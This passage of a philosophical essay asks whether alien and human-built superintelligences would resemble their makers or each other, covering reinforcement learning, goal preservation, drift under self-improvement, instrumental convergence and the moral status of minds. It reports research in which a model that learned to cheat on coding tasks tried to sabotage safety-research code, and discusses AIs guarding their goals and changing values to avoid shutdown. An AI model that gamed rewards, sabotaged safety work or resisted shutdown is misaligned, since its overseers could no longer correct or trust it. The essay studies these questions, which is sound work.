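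Talking to the assistant is unlikely to settle which of these is right, because a good enough actor would give the answers expected of the character. Better evidence would be an aim that the network pursued whatever character it was playing. If the helpful assistant, a pirate and a weather forecaster all quietly steered towards the same outcome, and none of them had any reason to want it, that would suggest an agent underneath. Strange internal machinery would not be enough, because a mechanism can be very different from the characters it produces without having aims of its own.

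The answer would affect where alien machines belong in mindspace. Suppose humans and aliens each train a network on their own records. If only the characters have motives, each machine's motives will be near those of its makers, and the two machines will be about as far apart as the two species. But if there is an agent underneath, and its goals come from the job of predicting text, the two agents could be near each other and far from both species, because both networks did the same job.

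### What reinforcement learning adds

After training a model on text, companies use *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts a task many times and training makes the more successful kinds of attempt more likely. The effect on human-likeness depends on what counts as success. When people rate the answers, the model picks up their judgements, including their weakness for flattery. People have less influence when a program checks whether a proof or a piece of code works, because at this stage they shape the model only through their choice of problems.

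In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described an unusually pure example of the second kind. It took a model that had learned from text and rewarded it for setting out its answers properly and getting them right, without first showing it examples of good reasoning. The model, called R1-Zero, improved its score on a difficult American school mathematics competition from 15.6% to 71%. Because the reward didn't depend on writing the way people do, its reasoning also became hard to read and switched between languages. When DeepSeek added a reward for sticking to one language, performance fell slightly.

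Researchers disagree about whether this training creates new ways of thinking or just makes some existing ones more common. Yang Yue and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better when given one attempt at each problem, but the original models solved as many problems or more when given hundreds, which suggests that the successful methods had been in them from the start. But Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia (2025) trained a model for longer and on more varied tasks, and it solved some problems that the original never solved, however often it tried. A short course of reinforcement learning may mostly select from what a model learned from human text, while a long one may go beyond it.

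Training can also change a model's motives. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) let a model learn to cheat on programming tasks. It then misbehaved in ways no one had rewarded, and in 12% of trials it tried to sabotage code for safety research. The researchers repeated the training but told the model that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model still cheated, but the wider misbehaviour fell by 75–90%. So the sort of agent the model became depended on both the rewards and what the cheating meant in human terms, which the model had presumably learned from human writing.

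That suggests reinforcement learning doesn't wipe out everything a model has learned from people. It is weaker evidence about future models, because these experiments used fairly modest amounts of such training. The more a machine learns from the results of its own actions, the more it is shaped by the problems it works on rather than by its makers' records.

### Learning with almost nothing from the makers

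Taken far enough, this becomes the fourth route, in which the makers supply an environment and a measure of success but hardly any examples. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero (2017) is a small-scale case. It started with the rules of the board game Go and learned everything else by playing against itself. After three days of training, it won by 100 games to none against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

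AlphaGo Zero rediscovered corner openings that human players had developed over centuries, though it later preferred variations they had not used. But it grasped the ladder, a chase that can run right across the board, only late in its training, even though this is one of the first patterns human beginners learn. A human can see the ladder as a single shape heading for the edge, while the program had to discover move by move that it worked.

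Everything AlphaGo Zero had in common with human players came from the game. If aliens also played Go and built a similar program, their program would probably resemble AlphaGo Zero much more than either program resembles its makers. But Go has exact rules and an undisputed winner, and few things people care about are like that.

When the measure of success poorly matches what the makers want, the machine is shaped by the measure instead of their intention. In 1994 the computer artist Karl Sims used simulated evolution to produce virtual creatures that could move quickly. Some of them grew very tall and fell over, which counted as moving quickly. Sims had wanted creatures that could walk or hop, but the score didn't include this. An alien engineer who made the same mistake with a superintelligence would learn what she had left out only by watching what it did.

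Bostrom's comparison is most convincing here. The makers may have evolved a fear of injury and a love of their young over millions of years, but the machine will acquire these traits only if they help with the score. If avoiding damage helps, the machine may come to avoid it as an animal does, but only for as long as doing so helps.

### Minds that nobody designed

In all four routes, somebody sets out to make a mind. In June 2025 about 25 researchers met at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to discuss *Dyson Minds*, hypothetical intelligences made of vast swarms of machines that draw energy from the surroundings of giant black holes. They are named after the physicist Freeman Dyson, who proposed that advanced civilisations might surround their stars with energy collectors. The researchers wanted to work out what astronomers should look for, and Curtis and colleagues report that this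 depends partly on where the mind came from.

They distinguish *engineered* minds from *emergent* ones. A civilisation builds an engineered mind on purpose, and it may or may not inherit its builders' motives. An emergent mind grows out of interactions among machines that may have started as separate devices, and its motives have no connection with those of any outside civilisation. Astronomers might be able to tell the two apart, because an engineered swarm could have regular patterns in its structure or power use, while an emergent one might be irregular enough to look like a natural object.

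The larger a superintelligence is, the harder it is for its makers to pass on a purpose to it. Signals between the parts of a swarm around a giant black hole could take days or even years to arrive, so the parts would have to make most decisions alone. To build the swarm as one coherent mind, its makers would also have to keep the same intention for tens of thousands of years, which is longer than humans have had writing or farming. Curtis and colleagues think that many such systems might be more like an ecosystem, in which some parts cooperate and others compete, than a single mind.

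The workshop's ideas are speculation, since nobody has detected a Dyson Mind. But the distinction complicates Bostrom's comparison. If machines in a swarm compete for energy, and the successful ones make more machines like themselves, natural selection has started again. It would favour machines that protect their equipment, defend their energy supply and help their copies. If they met the same neighbours repeatedly, it might also favour machines that reciprocate and punish cheats, for the reasons that Axelrod and Hamilton gave. Such a mind's motives might be closer to human ones than those of a superintelligence that engineers had designed to count grains of sand, even if it had inherited nothing from the civilisation whose machines it grew from.

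## Whether superintelligences drift away from their makers or towards one another

A superintelligence might closely resemble its makers when they switch it on but hardly at all a thousand years later. If it can rewrite itself or build its own successors, its position in mindspace may change many times. It might stay roughly where it started because it protects its goals. It might drift, as competition or error makes each successor slightly different from the last. Or it might converge with superintelligences from other civilisations, whatever their makers were like.

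Self-improvement could involve more than a single program editing its own code. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a research organisation made up of AI agents, people and automated tests could also improve itself, provided the gains from one cycle help produce the next. It is still uncertain whether such a process can continue with little human direction, so the forecasts rest mainly on arguments about idealised minds.

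### Why a mind might protect its goals

In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro expects almost any sufficiently powerful AI to keep its goals. Suppose a machine that wants to calculate digits of pi could change itself in two ways. One change would make it calculate 1% faster for as long as it ran. The other would make it want to look for prime numbers instead. It would then calculate no more digits, which would be a disaster by the standard of its current goal. Omohundro predicts that such machines will study themselves closely before changing anything, make their goals explicit and guard them. He calls this a drive, which *Paper on the Basic AI Drives* (2007) defines as a tendency that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts it.

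Bostrom calls the same tendency *goal-content integrity*. It applies only to final goals, which an agent wants for their own sake, because any sensible agent changes its subgoals as it learns. Bostrom thinks that for software that can copy itself, keeping its goals may matter more than keeping a particular machine running. The pi machine could let a copy take over its work and lose little, but a copy with different goals would abandon everything the pi machine cares about. A mind could therefore keep its motives for a million years while its architecture changed beyond recognition.

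The argument assumes that the machine judges possible futures by its present goals. Suppose the pi machine could give itself the goal that 2 be an even number. It would reject the change if it judged the resulting future by its present goal, because that future contains no new digits. But if it judged each future by the goal it would have at the time, it would accept, because the new goal would always be fully met. Tom Everitt and colleagues (2016) proved similar results for idealised agents.

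Even a machine that uses its present goals might sometimes change them. Bostrom lists four reasons:

- It may need others to trust it, and so adopt keeping its word as a final goal.
- Others may care what its goals are and treat it accordingly.
- It may have a goal about its own goals, such as becoming compassionate.
- Part of a goal may take up a lot of storage and hardly ever matter.

People also change their final goals deliberately. A couple who do not much like children may decide to have one, expecting that they will come to love it for its own sake.

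### Whether dropping a goal is a mistake

In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, a post about a paper written with Helena Ward and Jen Semler, Rhyss argues that a perfectly rational agent could give up its goal. Instrumental rationality requires you to take suitable means to the goals you have. Once you drop a goal, that requirement no longer applies to it, so you are never failing to pursue a goal you have.

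A critic in the LessWrong discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* replies with the case of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day, she will lose interest and never finish. She chooses not to press it. The critic thinks this choice is irrational, because she still wants a blue wall when she makes it. She does nothing wrong by leaving the wall alone on the second day, since she no longer cares about it.

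The critic seems right if Marian wants the wall to end up blue. But she might want to paint it only for as long as she feels like painting, as people do with hobbies, in which case she has no reason to press the button. Which kind of goal a superintelligence has depends on how it came about. Rhyss accepts that there may be other reasons to expect an AI to keep its goals, and claims only that rationality alone does not require it to.

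This matters for aliens because Omohundro and Bostrom meant their argument to cover minds very unlike any we know. A mind that didn't care about losing its goals might still keep them, but it would have no reason to correct an error that changed them.

### Repeated copying

A mind that wants to keep its goals may still fail, because it cannot work out in advance everything a much cleverer successor will do. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) mentions a line of research on how an agent could justify trusting a successor that it cannot fully simulate. In 2013 Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described a mathematical obstacle to such trust. Suppose a mind builds a successor only if it can prove that everything the successor proves is true. By Löb's theorem, a result in logic, no consistent system of reasoning of the relevant kind can prove this about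 itself. The mind could therefore approve only successors that use a weaker system, and each generation could prove less than the one before.

Researchers have found partial ways around the obstacle, and a mind could also settle for strong evidence, as engineers do with bridges. But evidence leaves some chance of error at each step. *SAHOO* (2026) proposes a way to catch such errors before they compound in present-day systems that repeatedly revise their own work. It looks for warning signs such as a shift in vocabulary, which may accompany a shift in values. According to *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, outcomes related to a model's goals and conduct can change over a short run of updates. What happens over long runs is an open question.

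The ten-bit model of mindspace shows how quickly small errors could add up. A mind in it counts as human-like if its first seven bits match the human reference. Suppose that somebody copies the reference, then copies the copy, and so on, and that each bit flips with probability f in each round. A bit that flips twice is back where it started, so it matches the reference after n rounds if it has flipped an even number of times. The probability of that is

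(1 + (1 − 2f)<sup>n</sup>)/2

Raising this to the seventh power gives the chance that all seven bits match.

| Rounds of copying | Human-like if f = 0.05 | Human-like if f = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 99% |
| 10 | 6% | 93% |
| 100 | 0.8% | 51% |
| 1,000 | 0.8% | 2% |
| Endless | 0.8% | 0.8% |

With endless copying, the share falls to 0.8%, the same as if we picked minds at random. A lower error rate only delays this. A machine that revised itself once a day would complete a thousand rounds in less than three years.

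The errors don't have to accumulate, though. If engineers made every new mind from the stored original instead of from the latest copy, 70% would be human-like in every generation, even at the higher error rate. A superintelligence could similarly keep a record of its first goals and check each successor against it. Copying a computer file exactly is easy, but applying an old goal is harder once the mind's picture of the world has changed, a problem Bostrom mentions in a footnote. An alien machine built to protect its makers' souls might develop a new physics that doesn't include souls, and there could be several defensible ways to translate the goal.

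Superintelligences that drift away from their makers can also drift towards humans. If the aliens' reference differs from ours on two of the seven bits, endless copying raises the share of human-like minds from about 0.2% to 0.8%.

### Competition between superintelligences

Goertzel argues that minds that guard their identity and goals might lose to minds that don't. Suppose superintelligence A will build any successor it can think of, while B will build only successors that continue B's identity. A can choose from every design B would accept and many others, so A is more likely to find the one that wins. He makes the same argument about goals, and expects the winners to be systems that simply build the most powerful successors they can.

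This can cause drift only if there is real competition, B's loyalty to its goals puts it at a disadvantage, and A's descendants stay as relaxed about their successors as A was. The second condition is the most doubtful. B can adopt a new architecture, build better weapons and gather more energy while still wanting to calculate pi, because all of these would help it calculate pi. Its goal is a handicap only if pursuing it diverts resources from the competition or makes others treat B worse.

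The third condition may fail too, because a mind that does not care what it turns into could turn into one that guards its goals. If the chance of this is 10% in each generation, about 65% of such lineages will produce a goal-guarding mind within ten generations. Its goals may then stop drifting, unless its rivals destroy it. Goertzel himself does not think simple competition between powerful AIs is very likely. A superintelligence that took control of its home planet early might have no rivals until it met one from another civilisation.

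Selection can already act on systems much simpler than superintelligences. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) describes coding agents that revise the software around them, and those changes persist into later versions. If engineers keep the versions that score best, they also keep any other traits those versions have, so better performance is not evidence that a system has stayed safe.

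An agent's goals are most likely to put it at a disadvantage when others can see them. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) argue in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* that the agent may then have good reason to change them. They imagine a machine that wants only paperclips and is still weak enough for its programmers to turn off. It could promise to look after them, but they would know that it could break the promise once it was strong. So it changes itself to care about their wishes as much as about paperclips, and lets them verify the change. It expects to make more paperclips this way than if they turned it off.

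Each such change can be sensible even if together they are catastrophic by the original values. In another of their examples, this machine has an ally that wants only thumbtacks. To trust each other, both come to value the two products equally. They then meet a stronger machine that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, and it threatens war unless they adopt its values. The extra thumbtacks that peace would allow seem worth the loss of every paperclip, so they agree, and the machine that once wanted only paperclips now wants to get rid of them.

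It could have protected itself by accepting only changes that also counted as improvements under all its earlier goals. But the thumbtack machine would have had less reason to trust an ally that could still reject changes because of its old goals. And if a superintelligence is far more powerful than anyone it expects to meet, it doesn't need to win trust and can keep its goals as they are.

### Agreement about means

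Superintelligences with different goals might still want many of the same things as means to those goals. For example, a machine that counts sand and a machine that calculates pi both need energy. In his *instrumental convergence thesis*, Bostrom argues that some intermediate aims would help with a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His examples are survival, keeping one's goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources.

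*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) distinguishes the claim that survival would help agents with many different goals from the claim that those agents are likely to pursue survival. A man who needs an expensive drug might live longer if he stole it, yet he may refuse to steal because he has other goals too. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects that the thesis usually imagines an agent with one overriding goal, whereas intelligent agents are flexible, and language models seem to express different values in different contexts. Still, most combinations of goals also require energy and time. Goertzel complains that nobody knows whether a "wide range" means 90% of likely minds or 0.01%.

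In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), the philosopher Christian Tarsney makes the idea more precise by considering an agent with random goals. Suppose one key opens doors 1 and 2, and another opens doors 1, 2 and 3. The second key is never worse, and if your favourite room is equally likely to be behind each of the three doors, it is better one time in three. But if one key opens doors 1 and 2 and the other opens doors 3 and 4, nobody can predict your choice without knowing what you want. Tarsney proves that in many choices, as in this one, neither option gives more power in a sense that would suit most goals. He thinks the thesis is more useful for predicting agents that have a good chance of near-absolute power, since a key to every door would suit almost anyone.

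Other philosophers are more sceptical. Gallow's *Instrumental Convergence?* tests the thesis with decision theory. According to Tarsney, Gallow concludes that some convergent aims exist but that power is not one of them. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that the thesis needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. Such an account would have to settle, for example, whether buying a lottery ticket promotes your goal of becoming rich or whether your chances must improve by more than that.

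Minds that pursue the same means become more alike in some of what they do, but not in their final goals. For example, a surgeon and a kidnapper may both want a fast car for different purposes.

Omohundro (2007) makes the stronger claim, in the abstract of *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence*, that self-improving systems converge on a single architecture. He reasons that inconsistent preferences waste resources. If you prefer Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis, you could pay to travel in circles forever. He argues that a mind that can rewrite itself will remove such flaws until it behaves as if it were maximising one consistent measure of value.

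Bostrom replies that a mind that never meets anyone clever enough to exploit an inconsistency may not find it worth fixing. Omohundro's "architecture" is also a pattern in a mind's choices, so even if he is right, a swarm of machines and an enhanced octopus brain could both choose consistently although their parts fit together in completely different ways.

### Agreement about right and wrong

Perhaps any sufficiently intelligent mind would discover how it ought to behave and then behave that way. If so, alien and human-built superintelligences would come to share their final goals. According to the orthogonality thesis, however, a mind of almost any intelligence could have almost any final goal, so intelligence does not guarantee that they would.

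András Kornai defends a version of moral convergence using an argument by the philosopher Alan Gewirth. Anyone who acts for a purpose needs some freedom and well-being to act. Gewirth argues that she must therefore regard herself as entitled to both, and that since she claims this entitlement only because she is an agent, consistency requires her to grant it to every other agent. The argument would apply to an alien or a machine as much as to a human. Its weakest step is from needing something to being entitled to it. A burglar needs the householder to stay asleep, but he doesn't have to believe he is entitled to that. A superintelligence could likewise guard its own freedom without making any claim about rights.

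Moral truths might still exist, and might motivate anyone who fully understood them. Bostrom points out that this would not refute the orthogonality thesis if a mind could excel at prediction and planning but lack the faculty that moral understanding requires. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) considers the suggestion that a truly general intelligence would reflect on its final goals. A superintelligence could presumably do so, but it would need some standard for judging them. If its only standard is the number of paperclips, it will normally conclude that it should keep the goal of making paperclips.

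Armstrong argues in *General Purpose Intelligence* that if all the superintelligences humans could build ended up with one of a few goals, then anyone trying to build one with almost any other goal would have to fail, even if they knew about the convergence and did everything possible to prevent it. Armstrong also imagines connecting a superintelligent question-answerer to an ordinary AI with any goal. The AI could ask what each of its options would lead to and choose the one that best served its goal. Anyone who thinks this combination is impossible has to explain why an AI with certain goals couldn't get accurate answers.

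He adds that if builders often miss their targets, their errors might well scatter superintelligences over a wider range of goals. This seems right unless something pushes the errors in one direction.

Armstrong's case against inevitable convergence is strong, but he claims only that intelligence puts very little constraint on goals. This leaves open how often superintelligences will share a goal. Miller and colleagues distinguish a weak orthogonality thesis, on which almost any goal can go with almost any intelligence in some environment, from a strong one, on which this holds in every environment. They accept that an unchallenged superintelligence could keep any goal, but think that rivals would limit which goals it could keep. In that case, superintelligences might become honest or cooperative because doing so benefits them, without any discovering a moral truth.

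### The chance of ending up near humans

An alien superintelligence could be near humans because its makers were near us and it kept the resemblance, or it could end up near us in some other way. Let c be the chance that the makers are near humans. Let k be the chance that, if they are, their superintelligence inherits that nearness and keeps it. Let a be the chance that it ends up near humans by some other route if either of those steps fails. The total is

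P = ck + (1 − ck)a

Suppose that c is 0.5, k is 0.3 and a is 0.05. The route through the makers has a probability of 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. The other routes add 0.85 × 0.05, or about 0.04, so P is about 19%. If k is 0.9 instead, P is about 48%. These values are invented, and the formula is mainly useful for showing which of them a forecast depends on. Someone who is sure that evolution makes aliens much like us should still give a low P if the aliens' machines soon lose the resemblance.

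The formula treats nearness as yes or no, though its result depends on which features we compare. For a general motive such as protecting some group, c may be high, but for caring about humans in particular it may be close to zero. The formula also leaves out time. In the copying model with the lower error rate, k would fall from 93% after ten rounds to 51% after a hundred. The formula uses the same value of a whether the makers were always strange or their machine lost its resemblance to them later, though the value could differ between those cases. It also counts all superintelligences equally, although humans are more likely to meet the kinds that spread.

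Convergence could change both k and a. If superintelligences all tend towards something human-like, a is large, and P is high even if few aliens resemble us. With k at 0.3 and a raised to 0.5, P is about 58%. If they all tend towards something remote from humans, k and a both shrink, and what their makers were like hardly matters.

### Near each other but far from humans

The formula does not cover how near an alien superintelligence would be to one that humans build. Both could drift far from their makers and end up close to each other, since the triangle inequality allows them to be 0.1 apart while each is 0.9 from humans.

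In the ten-bit model, if bits flip at random for long enough, two lineages match on all of the first seven bits only 0.8% of the time, as often as two minds drawn at random. Suppose instead that competition favours one value of each bit, so that each unfavoured bit has a 5% chance of switching in every round and never switches back. After 100 rounds, only about 0.6% of the bits that began unfavoured remain so, and two lineages have at least a 92% chance of matching on all seven, wherever they began. But if each favoured value is equally likely to match the human reference or not, the mind they are both approaching has only a 0.8% chance of being human-like.

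Moral convergence could have the same result. If there is a moral truth and every superintelligence finds it and acts on it, they will share a central part of their motives. They will be near humans in this respect only if human values are already close to that truth. Human confidence in those values doesn't show that they are, since the Babyeaters were just as confident in theirs.

Miller and colleagues describe how competition might push superintelligences towards the same goals. In their scenario, many superintelligences, including some from alien civilisations, compete for scarce resources. They all have the same technology, and any that falls slightly behind its neighbours dies. Each can gain a small advantage by caring a little less about its original goal and a little more about being a trustworthy ally or a dangerous enemy. Those that don't do this die out, and the survivors end up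 wanting almost the same thing.

These conditions are demanding. Superintelligences in distant galaxies may never meet, and those that do meet could agree to limit how much of their original goals they give up, though each would be tempted to cheat. There may also be no single best set of goals, since different ones might win near a black hole and in the empty space between galaxies. But if the conditions held, a human-built superintelligence would have much more in common with its alien rivals than with the people who built it. By the end of Miller and colleagues' story, paperclips, which were the machine's only goal at the start, have just a small percentage of the weight in its goals.

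## What nearness would mean for the line between human and non-human

Whether the human-built superintelligence in Miller and colleagues' scenario would still be "one of us" depends on who "us" refers to. The word "human" has at least three meanings, which people rarely have to separate because almost everyone they meet fits all three:

- By *descent*, a human is a member of the species *Homo sapiens*, born of human parents.
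- By *mental type*, a human is any mind of the kind that people have, whatever its ancestry or material.
- In the *moral* sense, a human is a member of the group whose interests count. People use the word this way when they tell a guard to treat his prisoners like human beings.

A baby born without most of her cerebrum is human by descent but will never have a human type of mind. The nurses who keep her comfortable still treat her as someone who matters.

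John Locke separated descent from mental type in 1694, using a story about a parrot in Brazil that supposedly gave a prince sensible answers. He thought even people who believed the story would call the bird a parrot, not a man. But it might still be a *person*, which Locke defined as a thinking being that has reason and can consider itself as the same thinking thing at different times and places.

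### Two minds and one power supply

Suppose two minds are running in the same building on Earth. One is a superintelligence that aliens made by enhancing a copy of one of their own brains. It dreads injury, enjoys company and misses its dead friends, and it feels all this much as people do. The other is an AI that a human company built. It speaks perfect English but feels nothing, and its only ultimate goal is to prove as many theorems as possible. The power is failing, and the engineer on duty can save only one of them.

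| Meaning of "human" | Alien superintelligence | Human-built AI |
|---|---|---|
| Descent from our species | No | Only if building counts as descent |
| Human mental type | Close in motives and feeling | No |
| Group whose interests count | Yes, if feelings are enough | No, if feelings are necessary |

If being human depends on descent, the alien is not human, and neither is the AI unless building something counts as having a child. The roboticist Hans Moravec called future robots humanity's "mind children" in a 1988 book. But people also built the AI's power supply, and nobody counts that as a relative. To belong to the family, the AI would have to resemble people, and apart from its English it hardly does.

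The alien is much nearer to us in mental type, at least for anyone who gives most weight to motives and feeling. It would also fit Yudkowsky's transhuman region, though it is an unusual sort of person, since it may grieve as a widow does but could hold a thousand conversations at the same time.

The engineer mainly needs to know which of them counts morally. She can't tell that from ancestry or mental type alone, because she also needs a view about what makes a mind count.

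### Loyalty, interests and personhood

The British philosopher Bernard Williams defended loyalty to our own species in "The Human Prejudice", published posthumously in 2006. He held that "she is a human being" can be a complete reason to help someone, without any appeal to her intelligence or self-awareness, just as a father doesn't have to explain why he puts his own daughter first. Williams didn't think the universe has a point of view, so he didn't claim that humans matter more from that perspective.

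Williams imagines benevolent, fair-minded and far-sighted aliens who come to manage the Earth and conclude that things will never go well there until humans are gone. If some humans found this reasoning convincing, Williams thinks other humans could properly ask them, "Which side are you on?"

The Australian philosopher Peter Singer thinks that species has no moral importance in itself. In *Animal Liberation* (1975) he argues that similar interests deserve equal consideration, whoever has them, and that anything able to suffer or enjoy its life has interests. Equal consideration can still lead to different treatment, since a pig doesn't need the right to vote. But if a pig and a child are in equal pain, the pig's pain matters as much as the child's. Singer uses the term *speciesism*, by analogy with racism, for giving a being's interests less weight because of its species.

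Singer's view clearly favours the alien, because the alien has interests and the AI has none. Williams's view gives the engineer less help. Neither mind is human by descent, so loyalty to humans gives her no direct reason to favour either one. It could favour the AI only indirectly, for the sake of the people who would miss its theorems.

Singer replies to Williams that people also ask "Whose side are you on?" in wars and ethnic conflicts, usually to shame anyone who doubts the cause. Williams had anticipated the comparison with racism. He thought racists generally feel they must give some further reason, such as a false claim about the other group's abilities, whereas "human being" works as a reason by itself. That may be true of many racists, but a racist who admitted that he simply preferred his own group would be no more reasonable for admitting it.

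Another way to attack Williams is to explain away his loyalty to humans. A contributor to *parfit singer aliens*, a forum discussion about who should fill the galaxy, asks whether caring about humanity's particular legacy is "just an evolved self-deception". Perhaps it is, but evolution also explains why parents love their children and why people feel sorry for strangers. Anyone who dismisses loyalty to humans because it evolved would need another reason to keep compassion.

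Williams is more convincing when he says that humans can only start from human values. But this doesn't settle whom those values cover. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, agrees that concern for all feeling creatures is a human value, which aliens may not share. He adds that a human can sincerely reject favouritism towards humans, just as a citizen can reject nationalism.

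A third group of philosophers thinks that what matters is being a person, and that a being is a person because of the type of mind it has. In 1973 the American philosopher Mary Anne Warren imagined a space traveller who lands on an unknown planet and has to decide whether its inhabitants are people or potential food. She proposed looking for consciousness, reasoning, self-motivated activity, communication and self-awareness, though she did not insist on all five. Shelly Kagan argued in 2016 that many apparent speciesists really hold a view of this kind. For example, hardly anyone thinks that Superman's interests count for less than a human's, even though he comes from the planet Krypton.

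The alien passes Warren's test easily. The AI is harder to classify, because it reasons, communicates, pursues its own goal and could presumably describe itself accurately, but is not conscious. If four of the five criteria were enough, the engineer would be dealing with two persons, one of whom could not feel any harm done to it. If consciousness is indispensable, as Warren's emphasis on the capacity for pain suggests, then personhood depends largely on it and her view moves closer to Singer's.

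The view also has trouble with newborn babies, who fail most of Warren's tests. Kagan suggests that someone who could have been a person may deserve more consideration for that reason. Singer can point to what babies feel. Williams needs no special explanation, because babies are human.

### A thousand small steps

A series of minds could also connect a human to an alien. Mind 0 is a woman in Leeds, mind 1,000 is the alien superintelligence, and each mind differs from the one before it by a thousandth of the total difference. The British philosopher Derek Parfit described a similar series in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In his version, surgeons replace more and more of his cells until the result is a copy of the film star Greta Garbo. He found it hard to believe that replacing a few particular cells could determine whether he survived or died.

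This series may have no first non-human mind, even though its far end is plainly not human, just as no particular second turns a child into an adult. Mind 0 is human, and it seems that such a slight change could never turn a human mind into a non-human one. But then mind 1 is human, and so is mind 2, and after a thousand steps the alien is human too. The same reasoning would show that a man with no hair isn't bald, so it must contain a mistake.

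Anyone who still wants a sharp line needs a basis for it. Descent won't provide one within the series, since engineers could in principle build every mind after the first in the same laboratory. Descent doesn't draw a perfectly sharp line on Earth either. The biologist Richard Dawkins imagines a woman holding her mother's hand, who holds her own mother's hand, and so on. At a yard per person, the chain would reach the common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees in under 300 miles, and every daughter in it would belong to the same species as her mother. Descent separates humans from aliens so cleanly only because no such chain connects them.

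Any limit on how far a mind can be from ours and still have legal protection would be arbitrary. Two minds on either side of the limit could differ by less than two sisters do, yet the law would protect one and let people switch off the other for fun. The limit would also fall in a different place if someone gave different weights to the features used to measure distance.

A small difference can matter a great deal, though, if it crosses a threshold. Water at 0.1°C is liquid, and water at −0.1°C normally freezes. Sloman expected jumps of this kind between minds, and consciousness might be one of them. But even if consciousness begins at a definite point, that point wouldn't separate the woman from the alien, because both are conscious and every mind between them could be too. It would separate them both from the theorem-proving AI, even though humans built it.

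Moral importance might instead fade gradually, so that mind 500 counts half as much as the woman. This avoids a sharp cutoff, but unless the steps have made mind 500's pain weaker, it is hard to see why its toothache should count half as much as hers.

People can also draw a line by agreement, as countries do when they set the voting age at 18. Elections need a fixed age, even though people don't suddenly become wise when they reach it. A legal line between kinds of mind could be useful in the same way, as long as people did not mistake it for a discovery. They would also have to decide whether it is worse to protect a mind that feels nothing or to fail to protect one that suffers.

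### Why aliens might be conscious

The engineer knew what each mind felt only because that was part of the example. Real observers would have to infer it without an agreed theory of consciousness. Schwitzgebel and Pober (2024) argue in *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness* that observers could still make some progress by asking how a being came to behave as it does.

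The argument about aliens concerns *behaviourally sophisticated* beings, which pursue goals, communicate and cooperate in complex ways. Schwitzgebel and Pober define these abilities by outward behaviour alone, so as not to assume that such beings are conscious. In outline, the argument runs:

1. Behaviourally sophisticated beings have arisen many times. Even one independent origin per billion galaxies would give at least a thousand in the observable universe.
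2. Without evidence to the contrary, humans should assume that they aren't specially privileged among these beings with respect to consciousness.
3. If only humans and a few others were conscious, humans would be specially privileged.
4. So humans should assume that consciousness is not confined to a few of these beings.
5. If some of them do lack consciousness, that should not be an arbitrary fact. Some striking difference should mark them out.
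6. So when people meet a behaviourally sophisticated alien, they should assume it is conscious unless they have a specific reason for doubt.

Premise 2 extends cosmology's Copernican principle, named after Copernicus because he argued that the Earth is not at the centre of the universe. Premise 5 is needed because humans would not have to be very lucky to belong to a conscious 10%. Schwitzgebel and Pober compare that to drawing two pairs at poker, whereas being the only conscious species would be more like drawing a royal flush.

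A specific reason for doubt might be that the aliens seemed unable to learn flexibly or represent themselves. Running on hydraulics instead of neurons would not be enough. The conclusion is only a starting assumption, and a good theory of consciousness could one day overturn it.

The most serious difficulty is that we may have learned we are conscious from a biased sample. Suppose there are 1,000 sophisticated species and, before considering our own case, we think it equally likely that all of them are conscious or that only ten are. If we treat ourselves as a random pick from the 1,000, we were certain to be conscious on the first hypothesis but had a 1% chance on the second. Learning that we are conscious then makes the first hypothesis 100 times as likely as the second. But if only conscious beings can learn this about themselves, anyone who learns it is conscious on either hypothesis,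 and the two remain equally likely.

Schwitzgebel and Pober consider this objection and reply that a being needn't be conscious to count as an observer. If aliens sent a report of a supernova, astronomers could use it without knowing whether the senders felt anything. They add that an alien surveying many civilisations would see no reason to single humans out. That is true, but the alien could check for consciousness directly only in its own case, so its sample would have the same bias. The point about outside observers supports treating similar cases alike, but not odds of 100 to 1.

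Soares objects that consciousness may be an accident of human history. He compares it to a habit of silently saying "I sneezed" after every sneeze. Dogs and humans sneeze for the same ancestral reasons, but those reasons don't explain the habit, so a sneezing dog might not share it even if everyone you knew did. Similarly, a species might evolve to plan and cooperate without whatever further process makes humans conscious. Soares puts the odds that many advanced alien species are conscious at 1 to 2 or 1 to 3 against, but allows perhaps a one-in-four chance that his picture contains a huge mistake.

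The comparison assumes that consciousness is optional, like the silent remark. Schwitzgebel and Pober point out that in nearly all mainstream scientific theories, consciousness helps produce intelligent behaviour. If those theories are right, aliens who behave intelligently would be more likely to be conscious than the sneezing dog is to make the remark.

The Copernican argument doesn't require aliens to resemble humans in motives or architecture. People who accept it could consider a species conscious while finding its aims repellent or barely describable. So even if the argument succeeds, it is no evidence that evolved minds lie close together in mindspace.

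### Why copied behaviour is weaker evidence

Schwitzgebel and Pober don't extend the same assumption to every machine. A gopher snake shaking its tail in dry brush looks and sounds like a rattlesnake. A rattlesnake's rattle is a sign of venom, but a gopher snake isn't venomous and shakes its tail because of how predators react to the resemblance.

They call this relationship *mimicry*. It involves a model, a mimic and a receiver. The model has a visible feature that normally indicates a hidden one, as a rattlesnake's rattle indicates venom. The mimic has a similar visible feature, but the receiver's reaction to the resemblance explains it better than the hidden feature does. A toy that says "hello" when a child switches it on is a mimic. People who say "hello" usually intend to greet someone, but the toy says it because its makers knew children would hear it as a greeting.

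The argument about machines then has three steps:

1. When something is a mimic, its visible feature is not normally enough to show that it has the hidden one.
2. Many AI systems, including simple language models, are mimics of the outward signs of consciousness.
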